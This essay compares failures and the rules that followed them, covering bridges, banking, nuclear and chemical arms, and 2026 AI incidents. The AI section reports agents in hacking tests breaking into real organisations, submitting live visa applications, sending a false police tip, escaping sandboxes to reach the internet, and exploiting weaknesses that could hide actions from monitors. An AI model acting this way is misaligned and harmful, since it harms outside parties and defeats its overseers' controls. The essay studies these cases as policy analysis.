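The idea of a hotline was older than the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, credit it to the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who proposed a hotline in 1958. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* adds that American and Soviet drafts of a disarmament treaty in early 1962 already covered ways to prevent accidental war. The crisis is still the best explanation for how quickly the two countries reached an agreement. The American working paper that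 led to it dates from December 1962, and Miller (2020) recounts that a Soviet move in the talks surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis.

The hotline required the smallest concessions of the four controls, since neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

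### India's test and Iraq's hidden programme

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, so the test did not break that treaty. The test showed exporters that a buyer could use civilian equipment to make a bomb.

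Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began to meet in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in early 1978 they published guidelines on what to sell and on what conditions. The test was the main reason for the group, but exporters in the NPT had been working since 1971 on a list of goods that needed IAEA checks. They published that list four months after the test. The new group's main addition was France, a large exporter that had stayed out of the treaty.

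The guidelines are voluntary, and the suppliers have made exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India itself from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspection. Supporters thought this would bring a responsible country closer to the non-proliferation system, while critics thought it rewarded India for staying outside.

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and IAEA teams with much wider powers found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly on a site that inspectors had been visiting for years. Under the standard agreement, inspectors checked that a country had not diverted the material it declared, and they rarely looked for anything it had not declared.

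In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information, quicker access and the right to take samples that may reveal undeclared work. These measures closely matched the failures that prompted them, which involved Iraq as well as North Korea and Romania, where inspectors had found undeclared plutonium. But before 1991 the board had hardly used its existing power to demand special inspections, so part of the problem was reluctance rather than a missing rule.

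Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that 140 countries have accepted the protocol. Acceptance is voluntary, and a government with something to hide can refuse the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

### Rules written in advance

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. No country had done so, although a high-altitude American nuclear test in 1962 had damaged satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. Like blinding lasers, bombs in orbit were easy to give up. Missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to maintain. The treaty provides for visits to bases on the Moon but not for inspection of satellites. No country has been shown to have broken the ban, though since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denies.

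The NPT required much more and was based on a forecast. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He relied on a secret study in which McNamara named eight countries that might get them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The treaty took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and gave the others access to civil nuclear technology.

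Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but it is hard to measure how much the NPT, an anticipatory rule, contributed to that. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, the four that built bombs were outside the treaty at the time, and the other four joined it and built none. The treaty may have restrained the countries that joined, or they may have joined because they had already decided against the bomb. Germany, Japan and Australia also had an American promise of protection.

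Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence because it had many gaps and weak inspections. He thinks it worked mainly in combination with protection from allies, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force, and that the habit of regarding nuclear weapons as illegitimate may have mattered most. India and Iraq then exposed gaps that suppliers and inspectors tried to close. The current system therefore combines a treaty meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons with fixes made after two failures.

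### Accidents with the weapons themselves

Treaties deal with what governments decide to do, but a bomb may also explode by accident, because an aircraft crashes or a wire touches the wrong contact. From 1961 to 1968 the US Air Force kept up to a dozen nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack on its bases could not destroy all its bombers.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber with a leaking fuel tank broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of nearly 4 megatons. One came down by parachute, and the fall completed most of the steps that would arm it in a real attack. The last steps could not work because a switch in the cockpit was still set to safe.

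Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have armed the bomb, and he concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. Other weapons engineers draw the milder conclusion that the switch prevented an explosion, as its designers intended.

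On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in southern Spain, killing seven airmen. One of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took nearly three months to find and raise it. The conventional explosives in two others went off when they hit the ground, spreading plutonium over the countryside. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants home. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crewman died, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off.

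None of these explosions was nuclear. To produce a nuclear explosion, a bomb of this type needs its ordinary explosive to go off at several points at almost the same instant, so that it squeezes the plutonium evenly. A crash or fire normally sets off the explosive at one point. Engineers call a weapon "one-point safe" if a detonation like this produces practically no nuclear yield, and the accidents at Palomares and Thule are evidence that these bombs were one-point safe.

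The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert within days of the Thule crash. McNamara had already tried to cancel the flights in 1966, because missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack without them. The Joint Chiefs objected, and after Palomares the two sides compromised on about four aircraft. The accidents prompted the Air Force to end the flights, which it could do because missiles had made them less necessary.

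In March 1968, less than two months after Thule, the Pentagon required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Officials had discussed such limits since the 1950s, so Thule did not inspire them, though it may have hastened their adoption.

Engineers can't stage enough bomber crashes to test a one-in-a-million limit. Two safety switches that each fail in one accident in a thousand will both fail in one in a million only if the failures are independent, and a fire can melt both at once. In the 1970s, Sandia engineers addressed this problem by enclosing the parts that set off the explosive inside an electrical barrier. A "strong link" in the barrier lets power through only after receiving a complicated signal that a short circuit is very unlikely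 to imitate. A "weak link" inside, which the bomb needs in order to work, fails at a lower temperature than the barrier, so a fire disables the bomb before it can destroy the barrier.

Weapons with this system entered service in 1977, nine years after Thule. In 1990, a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of the American stockpile had it. The military had been reluctant to spend money on old weapons it expected to retire.

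The best-known safeguard, the coded lock, was introduced to guard against theft or use without permission, neither of which had happened. Members of Congress toured bases in Europe in late 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few guards. Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. The lock does little to protect a bomb from fire, and it depends on the people who hold the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, which the Air Force has denied.

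### Near misses and what organisations learned

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the American nuclear force to compare two theories about accidents in dangerous technology. The first is that an organisation can run a hazardous system with almost no accidents if it trains people well, adds backups and learns from mistakes. The second comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complicated and leave no time to correct errors. Sagan chose the nuclear force as a hard test of Perrow's theory because it had plenty of money and strict discipline, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

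He found more near misses than the optimists would expect, many of them during the Cuban crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots headed for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view, and commanders learned that the warning was false after the expected explosion did not happen.

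Backups could also create new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell an attack from a broken communications link. If it had crashed into the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack. Sagan argued that planners had overlooked this danger.

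He also found that organisations often failed to learn from such events. Commanders blamed junior staff instead of a bad design, kept reports secret from other units that needed them, or treated a narrow escape as proof that the system worked. In November 1979, seventeen years after the false alarm in New Jersey, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force built a separate centre for such tests only after this incident.

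Defenders of the system reply that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. This deserves some weight, but the number of accidents is too small to prove much. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had the same chance p of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of none in 32 would be

(1 − p)³²

which is still 5 percent when p is about 9 percent. The record therefore rules out a very high risk, but it cannot distinguish one in twenty from one in a million. Several of the early bombs also had no nuclear core on board, so those accidents tell even less. Confidence that the risk is tiny has to come from tests and from knowledge of how the weapons work.

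Sagan's evidence is also limited because he looked for failures in an organisation that kept many secrets, and nobody has counted how often it quietly corrected a fault. The end of airborne alert and the new designs show that it could learn. But the organisation took years to fit a known remedy to old bombs, much as bridge owners left old piers unprotected.

### After New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals with the SALT I agreement of 1972. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. (The real number of warheads was somewhat higher, because the treaty counted each bomber as one.)

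Much of the treaty had stopped working earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. For three years each side had to judge the other's compliance from satellites and other intelligence.

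Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. American officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's short-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Both gaps are real, but letting the treaty lapse closed neither and removed the legal limit on the long-range weapons it did cover.

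According to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang, 2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China has long insisted that both countries make deep cuts before it accepts any limit. Russia wants any limits that include China to include Britain and France too.

Other agreements have weakened. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests in 2023. The United States had never ratified the 1996 treaty, which has never taken effect. These decisions came as relations between the governments got worse and each came to think that the limits favoured someone else. No nuclear accident or attack prompted them. The partial test ban and the NPT remain in force.

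In February American and Russian negotiators agreed that talks should start soon. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated a sentence from 1985, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, but that Xi did not repeat his demand that America and Russia make cuts first. He proposed a crisis-communication system for the three powers. Like the hotline of 1963, it would not require any of them to give up a weapon.

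## AI rules before and after the incidents of 2026

Governments began to write rules for frontier AI before it had caused a disaster, as diplomats had done for gas shells and blinding lasers. Then, in the summer of 2026, several companies found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody died, but the break-ins are an early test of whether AI rules will follow failures as rules for bridges and banks did.

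### Rules written in advance

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, must manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. If a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, its developer must normally test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

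The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

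The United States has no equivalent federal law. A year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California's governor signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not ban companies from releasing dangerous models.

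New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. To get Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois first regulated narrower uses of AI. It banned AI therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

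AI companies also wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will have in place by the time a model has them. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and according to Semafor it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

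The companies reasonably argue that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a promise to pause only when ahead does not help in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### The break-ins and how the public learned of them

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the main cases:

| Incident | Who was affected | How it became public |
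|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and OpenAI named its own agents on 21 July |
| Anthropic models | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July after reviewing its tests |
| A Meta model | One company | Meta announced it on 5 August |
| Google's Gemini, May | Three companies | Google confirmed it on 18 September after questions from The Wall Street Journal |
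| An OpenAI agent, 18 June | An Australian Medicare statistics site | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |

The known harm was small. The Medicare site held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Both accounts may be right, because non-public data need not include personal information.

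The Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all began during tests of the models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets but reached real ones. The startup Irregular ran the Meta and Google tests, and it attributed the Meta break-in to a test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. So there were fewer separate failures than there are companies on the list.

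Anthropic and Meta were the only companies to come forward before an outsider had found or asked about the break-in. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* recounts that even they went looking because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has said it learned of its own agents' attack days later, from Hugging Face. The Medicare case took 98 days to become public, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal it.

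OpenAI did not act on warning signs before the July attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this. Other researchers agreed that it looked like an attempt to find a way in, but saw no evidence that it had worked. OpenAI has admitted that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have prompted it to act sooner.

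More cases came out in the autumn. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not notice the mistake for about two months. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of these incidents may have been minor.

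### Responses from July to December

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

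The political pressure grew most in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 170 million views within a week. Four days later Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and gave the Hugging Face attack as a major reason. The California bills under discussion that month included two introduced in early 2025. Senate Bill 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405 began as a plan for a register of AI auditors.

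Later in September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the pause about halfway through. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape from its test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they revealed.

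Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

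On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The delay is better evidence of a change than the short pause, because the company held back a product it had planned to sell.

In the last week of September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for their countries to communicate about AI incidents. An opinion article in Common Dreams objects that Trump rejected wider cooperation because he thought America was ahead. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

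A day later the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) explains that the FTC had launched the investigation earlier in the year. Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the reason. The FTC subpoenaed both companies later, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the subpoenas with the break-ins.

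Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force declared that companies must report incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the force announced no penalties or means of enforcement. About a week later, the force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the force was still considering a requirement, companies probably did not yet face one that a court would enforce.

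On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies he named, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the court order and the loss of profits would matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

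Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and legislators from both parties have proposed AI bills. But in early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on what a final law should contain.

### Which responses are binding

The responses can be sorted by whether they have legal force and whether they began before OpenAI's announcement in July:

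| | Already under way | Began after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act, FTC investigation | FTC subpoenas, California's lawsuit |
| Voluntary | Company safety frameworks, talks on federal testing standards | Training pauses, GPT-6.1 Astra delay, White House accord, federal guidance on incidents, US–China channel |
| Proposed in Congress | June draft of the FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

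The new responses with legal force, investigations and a lawsuit, apply existing law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, thinks existing law can do a lot, pointing out that the law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already covers AI companies. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, doubts that it offers a clear-cut answer. Much computer-crime law depends on what a person intended, and in these cases no person had told the agent to break in. California's suit may settle part of this, but no court has yet ruled on it.

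The rules written in advance also covered the Hugging Face attack poorly. The EU's act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so OpenAI may not have had to report this one. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover what companies do with advanced models internally as well as what they release.

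Even the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the July attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the attack began. The sponsors had probably started writing the bill before they knew what had happened, since two days is very little time to write one.

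The FRONTIER Act is a better fit. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It grew out of a draft from June, before the attack was public. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that draft would also have overridden state AI rules for three years. In November one of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress had passed the June draft quickly, it could have weakened state oversight just before the break-ins became known.

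In mid-October, three federal agencies published the guidance that most closely matches the failure. As Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), an incident under this guidance includes an agent taking significant actions nobody asked for and getting past its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, such as the probing in May. It recommends that developers keep records that agents cannot alter and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. But it is voluntary, and companies have a reason to hold back because a candid report could help someone sue them.

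### Warning shot or distant event

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, and there is good evidence that the industry took it as one. Other companies searched their records and found break-ins they had not known about, OpenAI stopped training and delayed a product, and Amodei used the attack to argue for slowing down. The federal guidance on incidents also addresses this kind of failure.

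An article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval about comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons takes the opposite view. It argues that the incidents are far from most people's daily experience and have not caused large-scale damage. They alarmed Washington, but on their own they are unlikely to produce the steady political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

The November elections seem to be only weak evidence against this. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two issues, so the poll cannot show how many people were voting about rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about local effects,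 since data centres can raise household electricity bills and take over nearby fields.

A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This is more direct evidence of worry about AI, but it does not show how much of the worry came from the break-ins and how much from Coxon's posts. Coxon resigned seven weeks after the attack became public, and much of the political response came after his resignation. His warning that AI might kill everyone probably reached many people who had never heard of Hugging Face.

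Bonta blames the July attack on a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, not on rogue machines. He considers it a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. On that view, the attack called for ordinary enforcement against a careless company, whether or not it also revealed a larger danger.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents will produce no lasting rules. By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and Congress took eight months to require bridge inspections after the Silver Bridge collapse. The new Congress will meet in January, but Trump favours self-policing and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A united Democratic party would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, by the seat counts in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy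 Roundup* (2026).

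## How the cases compare

Congress required bridge inspections eight months after the Silver Bridge fell, but the states had no inspection standards to follow until 40 months after the collapse. The table uses 40 months because it measures the delay from the failure to a rule that people had to obey. For agreements between governments, it measures to the date they adopted or signed the text, because treaties bind each government from a different date. This understates how long treaties took to become binding.

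| Failure | Earliest documented warning | Rule that followed | Months | Who bore the harm | Who could enforce it | Loosened since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay Bridge, December 1879 | Higher wind pressures in print by 1873 | Wind-pressure rule, mid-1881 | 18 | Train passengers and crew | Board of Trade | No |
| Quebec Bridge, August 1907 | Overweight steel, early 1906 | No code | – | Bridge workers | – | – |
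| Tacoma Narrows, November 1940 | Wind failures from 1818 | No law, but wind-tunnel tests became normal | – | The bridge's owner | – | – |
| Silver Bridge, December 1967 | None known | Inspection standards, April 1971 | 40 | Road users | Federal highway agency | No, tightened in 1988 |
| Sunshine Skyway, May 1980 | Coast Guard study, 1979 | Ship-collision code for new bridges, 1994 | About 168 | Road users | Federal highway agency | No |
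| Key Bridge, March 2024 | Ship strike on the same pier, 1980 | None yet for old bridges | 32 so far | Road workers | – | – |
| Bank trading losses, 2007 | Basel Committee, 1996 | Stressed VaR, end of 2011 | About 53 | Shareholders, then the wider economy | National supervisors | Briefly, in 2020 |
| JPMorgan's London trades, 2012 | OCC bulletin, 2000 | Model guidance, April 2011 | Rule came first | Shareholders | Bank supervisors | Yes, in 2026 |
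| Gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Hague declaration, 1899 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 122 | Soldiers | Nobody | No |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Not established | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 113 | Islanders and fishermen | Nobody | No |
| Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Hotline proposal, 1958 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 | A near miss for both countries | Nobody | No |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Exporters' talks from 1971 | Export guidelines, early 1978 | About 44 | Nobody directly | Each exporting government | Yes, for India in 2008 |
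| Iraq's gas attacks, confirmed March 1984 | Gas in Ethiopia, 1935 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | 106 | Iranians and Kurds | Inspectors check, governments punish | No |
| Landmines, no single date | Mine protocol, 1980 | Landmine treaty, December 1997 | – | Mostly civilians | Member governments | Five countries left, 2025–26 |
| None (blinding lasers) | Swedish proposal, 1980s | Laser ban, October 1995 | Rule came first | – | Nobody | No |
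| AI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probing by 13 May 2026 | No new binding rule by early December | Under 5 so far | Hugging Face | Regulators and courts, under older law | – |

The delay between failure and rule can be measured in nine of these cases, and the median is about 53 months. That figure uses a 1971 date for the Silver Bridge, but the inspection rule that best fitted the bridge's actual weakness came in 1988, and using that date doubles the median to 106 months. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) says the whole process often takes a decade or more, because governments have to work out what happened and then write and apply a policy. Basel is an example, since banks in several countries are still waiting for the measure that will replace stressed VaR.

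The hotline was the fastest response. It required little of either side, but it may also have come quickly because the two leaders who agreed to it had been in danger themselves. Most of the people in the harm column, by contrast, had no say over the bridge or weapon that hurt them. Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, lists "proximity" among the things that decide whether a crisis brings real or only cosmetic change. He means how far people think the crisis has implications for "us", which depends on more than distance.

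### What recurs

All but two of the cases in the table have a warning on record. This is less damning than it looks, because few people search the files of bridges that are still standing. Owners have reported that fourteen American bridges exceed the risk limit for ship collisions. Most of those bridges will probably never fall, so nobody will cite the calculations as warnings. A warning counts most against the people in charge when they could have checked it easily, as at Quebec and the Key Bridge.

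Rules tended to address the last failure. After the Tay collapse, British designers had to allow for a strong steady wind, but that requirement would not have stopped the Tacoma deck from twisting. The Geneva Protocol covered the release of gas from cylinders, as at Ypres, but not stockpiling. Stressed VaR guards against another crisis like that of 2008. There is a decent reason for this, since investigators understand the last failure best. The Silver Bridge is an exception, because the inspections introduced after its collapse would have missed the crack that caused it.

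New rules also exempted much of what already existed, including bridges built before 1991, older nuclear weapons and the arsenals of five countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Owners know what they would have to pay to change something already in use, but the people whose lives the change would save do not know who they are. The risk lasts as long as the exempted stock does, which can be a century for a bridge.

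Vigilance faded too, though the last column combines different kinds of change. American supervisors softened their guidance on bank models after fifteen years. Finland and its neighbours left the landmine treaty because they had come to fear an invasion, not out of forgetfulness. The bridge rules have mostly stayed in force, but people became less careful. Designers stopped using John Roebling's stays, and Pittsburgh let the Fern Hollow Bridge rust even though its inspectors kept reporting the corrosion.

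### Where the cases differ

A bridge fails in one place and for physical reasons. Writing a rule about the wind over the Tay did not change the wind, so a sound rule kept working until someone built a different kind of bridge.

Traders react to the rule, so supervisors have to keep checking that a risk measure still works after they adopt it. JPMorgan's London office, for example, cut its measured risk by changing the model rather than by selling positions.

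A short delay means less for a treaty than for a design code, because governments can refuse to be bound by a treaty. Canada got its landmine treaty in fourteen months partly by going ahead without Russia, China and the United States.

AI combines these problems. A government can give orders to an AI company, as it can to a bank, but not to another government. It is also harder to say when an AI failure has happened. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts nuclear incidents, for which the IAEA provides standard categories, with AI harms that fit no clear category. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Some people would call that a disaster and others a near miss, so they would start counting the delay from different dates.

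### Disasters that changed nothing

The table is mostly a list of famous failures, so it cannot show how often failures lead to rules. If 30 out of 100 disasters were followed by a new rule within five years, but 30 out of 100 similar industries got a new rule in five years without a disaster, the disasters would have made no difference. A history covering only the 30 disasters that were followed by rules would still make it look as if disasters reliably produce them.

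Some of the missing cases are easy to find. Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, but supervisors did not change the Basel capital rule. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) suggests that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation. It also cites an opposite case, the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which Congress created without a preceding crisis.

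That chapter closes *Policy Shock*, a book with ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Balleisen and his co-editors say they chose crises after which regulation typically did change, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. Their cases can therefore show why one government tightens its standards while another reorganises an agency or makes only cosmetic changes, but not how likely a new disaster is to lead to any change.

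*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) comes closer to testing the general claim. Kahn studied the US House of Representatives after five disasters: Love Canal (a toxic waste dump in New York State), Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. According to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a news summary of the study, he compared representatives' votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002 with the same representatives' votes on 15 bills proposed soon after the disasters.

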